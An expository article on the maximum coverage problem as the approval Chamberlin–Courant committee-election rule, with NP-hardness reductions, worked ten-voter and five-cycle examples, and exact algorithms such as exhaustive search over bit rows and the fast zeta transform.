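# The maximum coverage problem: why it is NP-hard, and when small committees can be elected exactly

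## The problem, and the election that has the same form

The maximum coverage problem is a classical problem in computer science and operations research. Given a collection of sets, which may overlap, and a number k, the task is to pick at most k sets that together contain as many different elements as possible. A city with money for five fire stations faces this problem if it wants engines to reach as many homes as possible within ten minutes. Each possible site corresponds to the set of homes an engine could reach from there in that time. A society electing a small committee faces the same problem if it wants as many members as possible to have someone they support on the committee. In this case the problem defines a voting rule, and its difficulty matters in practice because somebody has to work out who won.

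Skowron and Faliszewski (2013), in *Approximating the MaxCover Problem with Bounded Frequencies in FPT Time*, define the problem with a set N of n elements, a family of m subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of N, and a whole number k. The goal is to choose at most k of these subsets so that their union is as large as possible. The number of elements in the union is the coverage of the choice. An element that lies in three of the chosen subsets counts only once. Overlaps like this make the problem hard, because if no two subsets overlapped, the k largest would be the answer.

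*Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) requires exactly k subsets instead of at most k. The maximum is the same in both versions, provided the family has at least k members. Every choice of exactly k subsets is also a choice of at most k, so the exact version cannot have a higher maximum. It cannot have a lower one either, because an optimal choice of fewer than k subsets can be filled up to k with any others, and adding a subset never removes an element from the union. Only the list of optimal choices can differ. Elections use the exact version because every seat must be filled.

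The problem is trivial unless k is smaller than both m and n. If k is at least m, we can choose every subset. If k is at least n, then for each coverable element we can choose a subset that contains it. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2011) also assume that k is smaller than both m and n for the election version, in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*.

### Set cover and dominating set

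The set cover problem is a close relative of maximum coverage. It starts from the same elements and subsets but has no k, and the aim is to cover every element with as few subsets as possible. Someone with a method for maximum coverage could solve set cover by running the method with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until all n elements are covered. The reverse is less direct, because knowing that full coverage takes twelve subsets is not enough to find the five subsets that cover the most.

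The dominating set problem has a graph as its input, that is, a set of points called vertices with lines called edges between some pairs of them. A dominating set is a choice of vertices such that every vertex either belongs to the choice or has a neighbour in it. The k-dominating set problem is the question whether k vertices are enough. Take five houses in a row, each a neighbour of the next. The second and the fourth dominate the row, because the first, third and fifth all stand beside one of them. To turn this into a covering problem, replace each vertex by the set that contains it and its neighbours; k vertices dominate the graph exactly when the k corresponding sets cover everything. Dominating set is therefore a special case of set cover, with as many sets as elements. (Graph theorists also use "k-dominating set" for a set that gives every vertex outside it at least k neighbours. In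 work on algorithms for covering, k is the number of vertices chosen.)

### From sets to ballots

On an approval ballot, voters tick every candidate they accept, without ranking them. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) studies rules that take such ballots and a committee size k and return a committee of exactly k candidates, or several such committees if there is a tie. The ballots form a table with a row for each of the m candidates and a column for each voter. Each row gives the set of voters who approve that candidate, and these m sets are the subsets in a maximum coverage problem whose elements are the voters. Electing a committee means picking k rows, and its coverage is the number of columns with at least one tick in those rows. A missing tick can mean indifference or dislike, and, as Lackner and Skowron point out, the ballot doesn't show which.

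The rule that elects a committee with the greatest coverage is named after Chamberlin and Courant, whose own proposal was more general. In *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions* (1983), they wanted an assembly whose debates, as well as its decisions, would be representative, and they proposed a variant of the Borda rule, which scores candidates by their positions in the voters' rankings. Each voter ranks all m candidates and is represented by the committee member she ranks highest. Her misrepresentation is 0 if that member is her first choice, 1 if her second, and so on up to m − 1 for her last. The committee with the smallest total misrepresentation wins. For example, a voter who ranks P, Q, R and S in that order is represented by Q on a committee of Q and S, and adds 1 to the total.

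This procedure does not limit how many voters one member may represent. Chamberlin and Courant compensated with weighted voting, so a member who represents sixty voters casts sixty votes in the assembly. Monroe's 1995 scheme gives each member one vote and requires the groups of voters they represent to be equal in size, to within one voter. As a result, even a single committee's score takes some work to compute, because moving one voter to balance the groups can force others to move.

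Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2008), in *On the complexity of achieving proportional representation*, write the general rule with a number μᵢⱼ for each voter i and candidate j, which measures how badly j would represent i. Rankings are one source of such numbers. Approval ballots are a simpler one: μᵢⱼ is 0 if voter i approves candidate j, and 1 if not. A voter then adds 0 to the total if the committee contains anyone she approves, and 1 otherwise, so for every committee

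total misrepresentation = n − coverage.

Minimising the left side and maximising coverage select the same committees. This is the approval Chamberlin–Courant rule, and computing it is exactly the maximum coverage problem. Any instance of maximum coverage is also an election in which each element approves the sets that contain it. A fast algorithm for one problem therefore gives a fast algorithm for the other, and a proof that one is hard applies to both.

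The approval version is the older of the two. Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer and mathematician, suggested it in 1895, according to *Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules* (2021). Chamberlin and Courant's weights have no natural place in this version, since a voter who approves two members of the committee could count towards either. Lackner and Skowron define the rule without the weights.

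Maximizing coverage and minimizing misrepresentation have the same exact solutions, but approximation guarantees for the two goals can have different consequences. Suppose some committee covers all of 1,000 voters. A method that guarantees nine tenths of the greatest coverage may leave 100 voters without a representative. A method that guarantees at most twice the smallest possible misrepresentation must leave none, because twice zero is zero. Skowron and Faliszewski therefore treat the two goals as separate problems.

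The rule can also be used outside ordinary elections. Lindeboom and colleagues apply it to Polis, an online platform where participants react to one another's statements. The statements are the candidates, the participants are the voters, and the committee is a short summary chosen so that as many participants as possible agree with at least one statement in it. Lackner and Skowron list other uses, including choosing sites for public facilities and varied results for a web search.

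### Ten voters and two seats

A small election shows most of what makes the problem awkward. Ten voters choose among four candidates for two seats, so n = 10, m = 4 and k = 2.

| Candidate | Voters who approve | Number of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| C | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 |
| D | 1, 6, 9 | 3 |

The most obvious way to fill the seats is to give them to the candidates with the most approvals. A takes the first seat, and B and C tie for the second. Choosing B leaves voters 9 and 10 with nobody they approve of on the committee, and choosing C does the same to voters 1 and 2.

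The committee of B and C is the only one that covers all ten voters. Voter 2 approves only B and voter 10 approves only C, so a committee missing either candidate leaves at least one of these voters uncovered. A has no seat despite being the most popular candidate. Half of A's supporters approve B and the other half approve C, so adding A to the pair would cover no one new.

With only one seat to fill, A would win with six voters. The best committee of two therefore does not contain the best committee of one, so a method that fills the seats one at a time can miss it.

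### What counts as a fast method

Working out an election with four candidates by hand takes a few minutes. To discuss larger elections, we need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who does the calculation. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that leads to the right answer on every input. Computer scientists measure its running time by counting elementary steps, such as looking up one entry in a table, as a function of the input's size. For an approval election, the input is essentially the table of ticks, which has m times n entries. Among inputs of the same size, they use the worst case, which is the input that needs the most steps.

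The worst case is a reasonable standard for elections. Procaccia and colleagues argue that an election's outcome must never take centuries to compute, however rare the ballots that would cause this. But the standard can be too pessimistic, since real ballots may have a structure that the worst case lacks.

The most important distinction in the theory is between polynomial and exponential growth. A running time is polynomial if some fixed power of the input size bounds it, such as N² or N³ for an input of size N. It is exponential if N is in the exponent, as in 2^N. At N = 400, N³ is 64 million steps, which take an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. But 2^N exceeds 10^100, more than the number of particles in the known universe, as Procaccia and colleagues observe. Raising N from 400 to 410 adds about 8 per cent to N³ but multiplies 2^N by 1,024. In the same time, a computer a thousand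 times faster could handle inputs ten times as large with an N³ algorithm, but only about ten units larger with a 2^N algorithm.

Polynomial time is only a rough stand-in for "practical". An algorithm that takes N^50 steps is polynomial but useless, while one that takes 2^N steps is practical at N = 20, where it takes about a million steps.

The theory deals mostly with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions. The decision version of maximum coverage is whether, given the ballots, k and a target T, some committee of k covers at least T voters. Anyone who could answer this quickly could also find the winning committee quickly. They would first find the greatest coverage by repeatedly halving the range of possible targets, which takes about twenty questions for a million voters. They would then remove the candidates one by one, each time checking whether those who remain can still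 reach the greatest coverage with at most k seats, and restoring the candidate if they cannot. In the example, with T = 10, A and D can be removed but B and C cannot, so B and C are the winning committee.

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP (short for "nondeterministic polynomial") is the class of decision problems for which every yes answer has a witness, meaning evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm can check an answer by solving the problem again. Maximum coverage is in NP, with the committee as the witness. Checking it means looking on each ballot for any of the k names and counting the voters who have at least one. That takes at most n times k look-ups, which is twenty for the example.

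A committee that covers T voters proves that T is possible, but a returning officer who announces a winner is also claiming that no other committee covers more, and there is no evident short proof of that. In the example, the ballots of voters 2 and 10 happened to provide one. In general, it may seem necessary to rule out every other committee.

The most famous open question in computer science is whether P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose yes answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Procaccia and colleagues call equality unlikely, which is the common view, but nobody has proved it either way. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, along with a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean had verified. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999,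 is that a certain puzzle in NP, setting N on–off switches to satisfy a list of rules, always needs time exponential in N. The refutation does not establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* A report in the Chinese science press, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), treats the refutation as an important step towards settling the question.

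## Why the problem is NP-hard

The decision version of maximum coverage is to determine whether any committee of k members reaches a target T. This is hard, although checking whether a given committee reaches T is easy.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The decision version of maximum coverage, which asks whether any committee of the given size reaches a target coverage T, is NP-complete. Finding the winning committee is not a yes-or-no question, so it lies outside NP. It is still NP-hard, because anyone who has the winning committee can answer the decision version by counting its coverage and comparing the number with T.

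### Reductions and their direction

The usual way to prove a new problem B NP-hard is to start from a problem A already proved NP-hard and translate it into B. In the standard definition, given by Procaccia and colleagues, a polynomial reduction from A to B is a function g, computable in polynomial time, that turns each instance x of A into an instance g(x) of B with the same yes-or-no answer.

With such a function, we can use a fast algorithm for B to solve A by translating the instance, running the algorithm and reporting its answer. If the translation takes N² steps, its output has at most about N² symbols, so a cubic-time algorithm for B takes about N⁶ steps on it, which is still polynomial. So if A has no polynomial-time algorithm, neither does B.

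To prove that committee elections are hard, we must translate a problem already known to be hard into committee elections. Beginners often do the reverse, but translating elections into a hard problem doesn't prove that elections are hard. For instance, Potthoff and Brams showed in 1998 how to find Chamberlin–Courant winners by integer programming, which means optimising a linear formula over whole numbers subject to linear constraints. Integer programming is NP-complete, but this translation is no evidence that elections are hard, because even finding the larger of two numbers can be written as an integer program.

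The definition also needs the time limit, because without it the translation could solve A by brute force and then output one of two ready-made elections, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. The translation must preserve both yes and no answers, because if it preserved only yes answers, it could send every instance to the same election with the answer yes.

### From set cover

The decision version of set cover is to determine whether some k of m given subsets together contain all n elements. Richard Karp proved it NP-complete in 1972, as one of a list of 21 problems. To reduce it to maximum coverage, we treat the elements as voters and the subsets as candidates, as before, and set the number of seats to k and the target T to n. Writing out the ballots takes about m times n steps.

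To show that the two answers always agree, suppose first that k of the subsets together contain every element. Then every voter approves at least one of the corresponding k candidates, so that committee covers all n voters. Now suppose that some committee of k covers n voters. There are only n voters, so each of them approves some member, and each element therefore lies in one of the corresponding k subsets. Skowron and Faliszewski say that the NP-completeness of maximum coverage follows immediately from that of set cover, since set cover is the case in which everyone must be covered.

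The problem is still hard when the committee doesn't have to cover every voter. If we add n voters with blank ballots to the election just built, no committee covers any of them, so deciding whether a committee can cover half of the 2n voters means answering the original set cover question. With a different number of blank ballots, the target becomes a third of the electorate, or nine tenths.

### From vertex cover: two approvals per voter

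The ballots in the first proof can be of any length, but a second proof shows that the problem is still NP-hard when all ballots are short. It uses the vertex cover problem, also on Karp's list, which is to decide whether a graph has k vertices that include at least one end of every edge.

The reduction makes each vertex a candidate and each edge a voter who approves only the two candidates at its ends. The number of seats is k, and the target is the number of edges. A committee covers a voter exactly when it contains an end of her edge, so it covers all the voters exactly when its members form a vertex cover.

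A cycle of five vertices, V, W, X, Y and Z, has the edges VW, WX, XY, YZ and ZV. In the corresponding election, the vertices are the candidates and each edge is one voter's ballot.

| Committee | Voters covered | Ballots left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| V, W (neighbours) | 3 | XY, YZ |
| V, X (not neighbours) | 4 | YZ |
| V, W, X (three in a row) | 4 | YZ |
| V, X, Y (not all in a row) | 5 | none |

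The cycle looks the same from every vertex, so each of the ten possible pairs matches one of the first two rows, and each of the ten possible trios matches one of the last two. Two candidates cover at most four voters, while three can cover all five. With T = 5, the election is therefore a no instance for k = 2 and a yes instance for k = 3. Approval counts don't help identify the winners, because every candidate has exactly two approvals.

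Counting is enough to show that the answer is no in this case, because two candidates with two supporters each cannot cover five voters. But counting isn't always enough. Suppose the graph consists of two separate triangles, which gives six voters and six candidates with two supporters each. Counting alone would allow three seats to cover all six voters, but touching all three edges of a triangle takes two of its vertices. Covering everyone therefore takes four seats, and three seats cover at most five voters. In a large graph many such obstructions can overlap, and nobody knows a method that always finds their combined effect in polynomial time.

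This reduction shows that the problem stays NP-hard when every voter approves exactly two candidates. This matters in real elections, because voters seldom list many names and some electoral laws limit how many they may list. Skowron and Faliszewski mention Polish parliamentary elections, where the limit is three. A limit of one would make the problem easy, since no two candidates would share a supporter and the k most popular would win.

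### Where vertex cover gets its hardness

Karp's result for vertex cover relies on an earlier result about logical puzzles. The puzzle 3-SAT, which is behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has N on–off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three settings, such as "switch 1 on, switch 2 off, switch 4 on", and requires at least one of them to hold. The question is whether the switches can be set to satisfy every rule.

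In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to puzzles of this type, and Leonid Levin found the result independently. Each problem in NP has an algorithm that checks witnesses. The proof describes a run of that algorithm with many switches, which record the contents of the computer's memory at every step. Some rules force each step to follow from the one before, and another forces the run to end in "yes". The switches can be set to satisfy all the rules exactly when some witness passes the check.

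To turn a 3-SAT problem into a vertex cover problem, we draw two vertices for each switch, one for "on" and one for "off", and join them by an edge. For each rule, we draw a triangle whose corners stand for the three settings in the rule, and join each corner to the switch vertex with the same setting. If there are N switches and R rules, we ask whether the graph has a vertex cover of N + 2R vertices.

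A cover must contain at least one end of each switch's edge and at least two corners of each triangle. A cover of N + 2R vertices therefore contains exactly one vertex for each switch, which we can read as its position, and exactly two corners of each triangle. The edge from a triangle's left-out corner to its switch vertex must still have a chosen end, so the cover contains that switch vertex. The corner's setting therefore holds, and it satisfies the rule. Conversely, if some switch positions satisfy every rule, we can choose the vertices for those positions and two corners of each triangle, leaving out a corner whose setting holds. Every edge then has a chosen end.

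Together with the previous reduction, this turns a puzzle into an election. A puzzle with 100 switches and 400 rules becomes an election with 1,400 candidates, 2,500 voters and 900 seats, in which every voter approves two candidates. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some committee of 900 covers everyone. (Karp himself reached vertex cover by another route, through the problem of finding a large group of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another.)

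### The hardness results for elections

By 1972 the mathematics was available, but nobody was yet applying it to voting. Kariv and Hakimi came close in 1979, when they proved that the k-median problem is NP-hard. In this problem, we must open k facilities so that the total distance from each customer to the nearest open one is as small as possible. If we read facilities as candidates, customers as voters and distances as misrepresentation, this is the general form of the Chamberlin–Courant rule. In 1989 Bartholdi and colleagues argued that computational difficulty counts against a voting rule. They proved that finding the winner is NP-hard under two well-known rules for ranked ballots, proposed by Charles Dodgson and John Kemeny.

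In their 2007 conference paper *Multi-Winner Elections*, Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar called several rules for electing committees "impractical" because choosing the winners is NP-hard. According to Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*, the conference paper mentioned the result for approval ballots without a proof, though it follows directly from the hardness of maximum coverage. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar published the proof in a 2008 journal article. It covers both the Chamberlin–Courant rule and Monroe's scheme, in which all committee members represent groups of equal size.

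The reduction starts from exact cover by 3-sets. Given n points, where n is divisible by 3, and a collection of triples of points, the question is whether n/3 of the triples cover all the points. Points become voters, triples become candidates, and there are n/3 seats. Since n/3 triples have n places in total, they can cover all n points only if no two overlap. A committee that covers everyone therefore splits the voters into groups of three, one for each member. This also satisfies Monroe's condition, so the same reduction works for both rules. Every candidate has exactly three supporters, so the problem is hard even when all candidates are equally popular.

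The hardness result for approval ballots does not cover Chamberlin and Courant's original proposal, which used rankings. A voter who ranks m candidates gives them m different misrepresentation values, so no ranking can reproduce a ballot that contains only zeros and ones. Skowron and Faliszewski credit Lu and Boutilier with proving that the ranked version is also NP-hard.

A short reduction from vertex cover shows how to get around the difference between the two types of ballot. Suppose the graph has E edges, with one voter for each. Each voter ranks the two ends of her edge first and second, then E filler candidates of her own, then everyone else. Every other voter ranks her fillers near the bottom. The question is whether some committee of k has a total misrepresentation of at most E.

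If the graph has a vertex cover of size k, electing it gives every voter her first or second choice. Each voter then adds 0 or 1 to the total, so the total is at most E. Conversely, suppose a committee of k has a total of at most E. Every voter must have an end of her edge or one of her own fillers on the committee, because otherwise she alone would add at least E + 2. Replacing each filler on the committee with an end of its voter's edge gives a vertex cover with at most k vertices. For the five-cycle, this construction produces an election with five voters, 30 candidates and a limit of 5 on the total.

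### From "NP-hard" to "unusable"

Such theorems don't by themselves show that a voting rule is useless in practice, though people often draw that conclusion. In their journal article, Procaccia and colleagues describe the rules as impractical "when the assembly is large", a more careful claim than the one in the conference paper. Even this claim requires more than the theorem, starting with the assumption that P ≠ NP.

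The reductions prove that maximum coverage is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not P = NP. The further claim that it has no polynomial-time algorithm depends on P ≠ NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not disprove that claim, because the new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time, as the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) shows.

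P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. On 23 November, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. It implies that no polynomial-size circuit limited to addition and multiplication can compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries in a square table. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) says that researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP is a claim about every algorithm, and it does not follow from a result about these circuits.

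Specialists disagree about how near a proof of P ≠ NP is. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that one was "not far". One of his reasons was that OpenAI had just determined exactly how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices must grow with their size. This required proving that no faster method exists, and he had not expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

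Lance Fortnow, also a complexity theorist, took the opposite view on 3 December in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He is confident that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in his lifetime, by people or machines, because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm and nobody has a good approach. A reader replied that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, even though they had to rule out every possible arrangement. This example shows that a proof can be possible even when it must rule out infinitely many cases, but it doesn't provide an approach to proving P ≠ NP.

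Settling whether P = NP might change little for someone running an election. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the winning committee exists, but Fortnow points out that it could be too slow ever to use. If P ≠ NP, he adds, there may still be programs that work well on the problems people care about.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a fast method could still solve most real elections exactly. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method must fail on infinitely many elections, since otherwise someone could repair it with a finite list of corrections. But these elections may be very rare in practice, because real ballots are not designed to encode logical puzzles. The theorem also concerns only the exact maximum coverage. A fast method may still come close to it, though other theorems limit how close.

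Procaccia and colleagues defend the worst-case standard for counting votes by contrasting it with research on strategic voting. There, NP-hardness is supposed to protect an election by making it hard to calculate a dishonest vote that benefits the voter. That protection is weak, because a manipulator may often succeed even if some cases are hard. But Procaccia and colleagues think that hardness in counting the votes can be "a mighty objection".

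The contrast is sound, but it doesn't settle whether elections ever produce ballots that the best available programs can't solve. Even if they do, an organisation could still complete the election by announcing a deadline in advance, after which the best committee found so far wins. But the result might then depend on the software, and a losing candidate would have good reason to resent that.

The theorem is also about how difficulty grows with the size of the input, so it has no consequences for any election of a fixed size. It matters which part of the input grows. Most of the input in a public election comes from the voters, and a large electorate adds little difficulty because it only lengthens the count for each committee. With 20 candidates there are about a million possible committees of all sizes, whether there are a hundred voters or a hundred thousand. The hard elections in the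 reductions have many candidates.

The elections built by these reductions also have many seats. The reduction from exact cover needs a third as many seats as voters, and the one from 3-SAT fills more than half of the places on the candidate list. A larger puzzle always becomes an election with a larger committee, so these reductions cannot encode ever larger puzzles as elections with five seats. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that their hardness proofs assume a number of winners that grows with the election. In the same article they prove that finding the winners takes polynomial time for any constant number of seats k. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2013) proved a finer kind of hardness, called W[2]-hardness, which concerns how quickly that time must rise with k. The warning in the 2008 article applies to elections such as one for a parliament with several hundred seats and a few thousand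 candidates. A board of five can be chosen from 30 candidates in only 142,506 ways, and a computer can check them all.

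## Trying every committee: the count, the method and the cost

To count the possible boards, suppose we fill the five seats one after another from 30 candidates. There are 30 choices for the first seat, 29 for the second, and so on down to 26 for the fifth, which makes 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 = 17,100,720 ordered lists. Each board appears in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of these lists, once for each order of its members, so dividing by 120 gives 142,506 boards.

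For m candidates and k seats, the same reasoning gives the binomial coefficient

C(m,k) = m × (m − 1) × … × (m − k + 1) / k!

where k! ("k factorial") is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Exhaustive search computes the coverage of all C(m,k) committees and keeps the best, so its running time depends mostly on this number.

### How fast the count grows

Two bounds estimate the count without the full calculation. The lower bound comes from writing the coefficient as the product of the k fractions m/k, (m − 1)/(k − 1), and so on down to (m − k + 1)/1. Subtracting 1 from both the top and the bottom of a fraction that is at least 1 never makes it smaller, so each of these fractions is at least m/k, and their product is at least (m/k)^k.

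For the upper bound, every factor in the numerator is at most m, so C(m,k) is at most m^k/k!. The number e, about 2.718, satisfies e^k = 1 + k + k²/2! + k³/3! + …, and one of the terms in this sum is k^k/k!. That term is therefore smaller than e^k, which means that 1/k! is smaller than (e/k)^k. Together,

(m/k)^k ≤ C(m,k) ≤ (em/k)^k.

For 100 candidates and five seats, the bounds are 3.2 million and about 475 million, and the true count is 75,287,520. The upper bound is always e^k times the lower one, or about 148 times here. The bounds are crude, but they are often good enough to distinguish a search that takes seconds from one that takes centuries.

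If k stays fixed while m grows, C(m,k) is a polynomial in m of degree k. For five seats it is m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)(m − 4)/120, which is close to m⁵/120 when m is large, so doubling the number of candidates multiplies the count by a little more than 32. From 50 candidates to 100, it rises from 2,118,760 to 75,287,520, a factor of about 36. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) notes that the polynomial-time result for fixed k, which Procaccia and colleagues proved for the Chamberlin–Courant rule, holds for the whole family of Thiele rules, which score a committee by how many of its members each voter approves.

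This is consistent with NP-hardness, because the exponent k grows with the size of the election in the hardness proofs. When half of the candidates win, the lower bound is 2^(m/2), which is exponential in m. In the 900-seat election that encodes a logical puzzle, the number of possible committees has 395 digits.

But a large k doesn't always mean a long search. Choosing k winners also chooses the m − k losers, so C(m,k) = C(m,m − k). Electing 45 people from 50 candidates involves the same 2,118,760 possibilities as electing five. For a given number of candidates, the count is largest when half of them win.

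### One row of bits per candidate

Checking 10,000 ballots for five names takes up to 50,000 look-ups. A computer can cut this to a few hundred steps by handling 64 voters at once.

Number the voters from 1 to n, and store a row of n bits (digits that are 0 or 1) for each candidate, with a 1 in the position of every voter who approves that candidate. The OR of two rows is a third row, with a 1 wherever at least one of the two has a 1. So the OR of all the members' rows marks the voters whom the committee covers, and the number of ones in it is the coverage. The election with ten voters and two seats has four rows and six possible committees:

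| Candidates | Row of bits, voters 1 to 10 | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0011111100 | 6 |
| B | 1111100000 | 5 |
| C | 0000011111 | 5 |
| D | 1000010010 | 3 |
| A and B | 1111111100 | 8 |
| A and C | 0011111111 | 8 |
| A and D | 1011111110 | 8 |
| B and C | 1111111111 | 10 |
| B and D | 1111110010 | 7 |
| C and D | 1000011111 | 6 |

Ordinary processors work on 64-bit words. One instruction computes the OR of two words, and most modern processors have another that counts the ones in a word. A row for 10,000 voters fits in 157 words.

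*CAGE* (Khorasanian, 2026) uses the same representation to compare methods that don't try every committee. When a candidate joins the committee, the program finds the number of newly covered voters by counting the positions that are 1 in the candidate's row and 0 in the committee's row. In the paper's example, two of four sets must be chosen to cover as many of eight elements as possible. Taking the set that adds most at each step covers six elements, but trying all six pairs finds one that covers seven.

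Combining five rows from scratch for every committee of five would be wasteful, since many committees have most of their members in common. The remedy is to number the candidates, add members in increasing order, and keep the union of the members chosen so far at every stage:

1. Choose a first member and keep a copy of that candidate's row.
2. Add a candidate from further down the list, and keep the OR of the new row and the previous union.
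3. When one seat remains, try every later candidate in it. Each trial takes one OR and one count. If the count beats the best so far, record it with the committee.
4. When the later candidates run out, go back a stage, replace the last member chosen with the next candidate on the list, and continue.

For 100 candidates and five seats, this takes about 79 million ORs of whole rows, compared with 301 million without the stored unions. In general, the number of stored unions with j members is C(m − k + j, j), because j members are worth combining only if enough later candidates remain to fill the other seats. The sum of these numbers for j from 0 to k is C(m + 1, k), which is less than twice C(m, k) as long as no more than half of the candidates win.

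For each committee, the computer therefore spends most of its time on n/64 steps, each consisting of an OR, a count and an addition. If we treat these three as one operation, the whole search costs about

C(m,k) × n/64 operations.

The program is a few lines long, and any two correct versions of it will report the same greatest coverage. It can also list every committee that ties for first place, which matters because Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023), in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, found that ties are quite frequent in elections of moderate size.

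### From counts to running times

The times in the next table assume a billion operations a second, which is a reasonable figure for one core of an ordinary processor.

| Candidates | Seats | Possible committees | Time for 10,000 voters | Time for 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 15,504 | 0.002 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 50 | 5 | 2,118,760 | 0.3 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 100 | 5 | 75,287,520 | 12 seconds | 20 minutes |
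| 30 | 15 | 155,117,520 | 24 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 10 | about 1.03 × 10^10 | 27 minutes | 45 hours |
| 100 | 10 | about 1.73 × 10^13 | 31 days | 8.6 years |

Extra seats increase the running time far more than extra voters do. With 100 candidates, going from five seats to ten multiplies the time by about 230,000.

The month-long search in the last row divides well among processors, because committees that begin with different candidates can be checked separately. A machine with 32 cores would finish in about a day, which is a reasonable wait for the result of an election with 100 candidates for ten seats. Adding an eleventh seat would make the search take more than eight times as long. Memory is not an obstacle, because the rows for 100 candidates and 10,000 voters take up only 125 kilobytes.

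### One table for all committees

When there are few candidates, a second method gives the coverage of every committee of every size at once. After a single pass through the ballots, its cost doesn't depend on the number of voters. It counts the voters a committee leaves out. A voter is uncovered exactly when every candidate she approves is outside the committee, so

coverage = n − number of ballots that lie wholly outside the committee.

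*Computing hypergraph width measures exactly* (2011) uses the same kind of count in graph theory, with groups of vertices in place of ballots.

The method uses a table with one entry for each of the 2^m sets T of candidates. It first goes through the ballots once and sets the entry for each T to the number of ballots that name exactly the candidates in T. It then takes the candidates one at a time. For each candidate, it goes through all the sets T that contain that candidate and adds to the entry for T the current entry for the same set without the candidate. At the end, the entry for T is the number of ballots that name nobody outside T, so the coverage of a committee is n minus the entry for the set of losing candidates.

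In the example, the ballots of voters 1 to 10 are, in order, B and D; B; A and B (three times); A, C and D; A and C (twice); C and D; and C. The entry for the set of A, C and D starts at 1, for voter 6. The pass for A adds the entry for C and D, which is 1, for voter 9. The pass for B doesn't change it, because B is not in the set. The pass for C adds the entry for A and D, which is 0. The pass for D adds the entry for A and C, which started at 2, for voters 7 and 8, and rose to 3 when the pass for A added voter 10. The final entry is 1 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 5, so five ballots lie wholly within A, C and D. The committee of B alone therefore covers 10 − 5 = 5 voters.

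After the passes for some of the candidates, the entry for T counts the ballots that name nobody outside T and name every member of T whose pass is still to come. Each pass drops the second condition for one more candidate, so after the last pass the entry counts all the ballots that name nobody outside T.

The method makes m passes over a table of 2^m entries. Each pass does an addition for only half of the entries, because each candidate belongs to half of the sets, so there are m × 2^m / 2 additions in total. Computing every entry separately would mean adding up 2^|T| terms for each set T, where |T| is the number of candidates in T, and 3^m terms altogether. For 20 candidates, the first count is about 10.5 million and the second is about 3.5 billion. The faster method is a classical one called the fast zeta transform, as Perles and Weinstein (2026) note in *A Fast Algorithm for Subspace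 Convolution*. *Trimmed Moebius Inversion and Graphs of Bounded Degree* (2008) presents it as a case of an algorithm that Yates published in 1937.

Suppose 10 million people vote on 20 candidates for ten seats. The bit-row method needs about 29 billion operations, which take about 29 seconds. The table takes one step per ballot to set up and then at most 21 million additions, which together take a few hundredths of a second. The table also gives the greatest coverage for every committee size from one to 20, which would help an organisation that hasn't decided how many seats to fill.

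Memory limits the table method. A table for 30 candidates has about a billion entries and takes up some 4 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. A table for 40 candidates would take up more than 4 terabytes. The method will also run more slowly than a billion additions a second once the table is too big for the processor's fast memory, because reading from a large table is slower than arithmetic.

With few voters, the table can be a poor choice even for 30 candidates. If only 1,000 people vote, nearly all of the billion entries start at zero. The bit-row method can try all 155 million committees of 15 in about 2.5 seconds, while the table still needs at least 16 billion additions. In *Treedy*, Koivisto (2013) concentrates on problems like this, where the collection contains far fewer sets than there are possible subsets. He describes the opposite case, where the two numbers are close, as largely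 understood, because the fast zeta transform makes every later query very fast.

The same transform also helps when there are few voters. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) solves set cover in 2^n steps times a power of n, using a table with an entry for each set of elements rather than each set of subsets. For an election, the method counts, for each group Y of voters, the candidates whose supporters all belong to Y. The k-th power of this count is the number of ordered lists of k candidates, with repeats allowed, whose supporters all belong to Y. Running the passes backwards, subtracting instead of adding, gives the number of lists that cover exactly the voters in Y. The greatest coverage is the size of the largest Y for which this number is above zero. For a jury of 20 people choosing from thousands of entries, this takes a fraction of a second,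 however many prizes there are.

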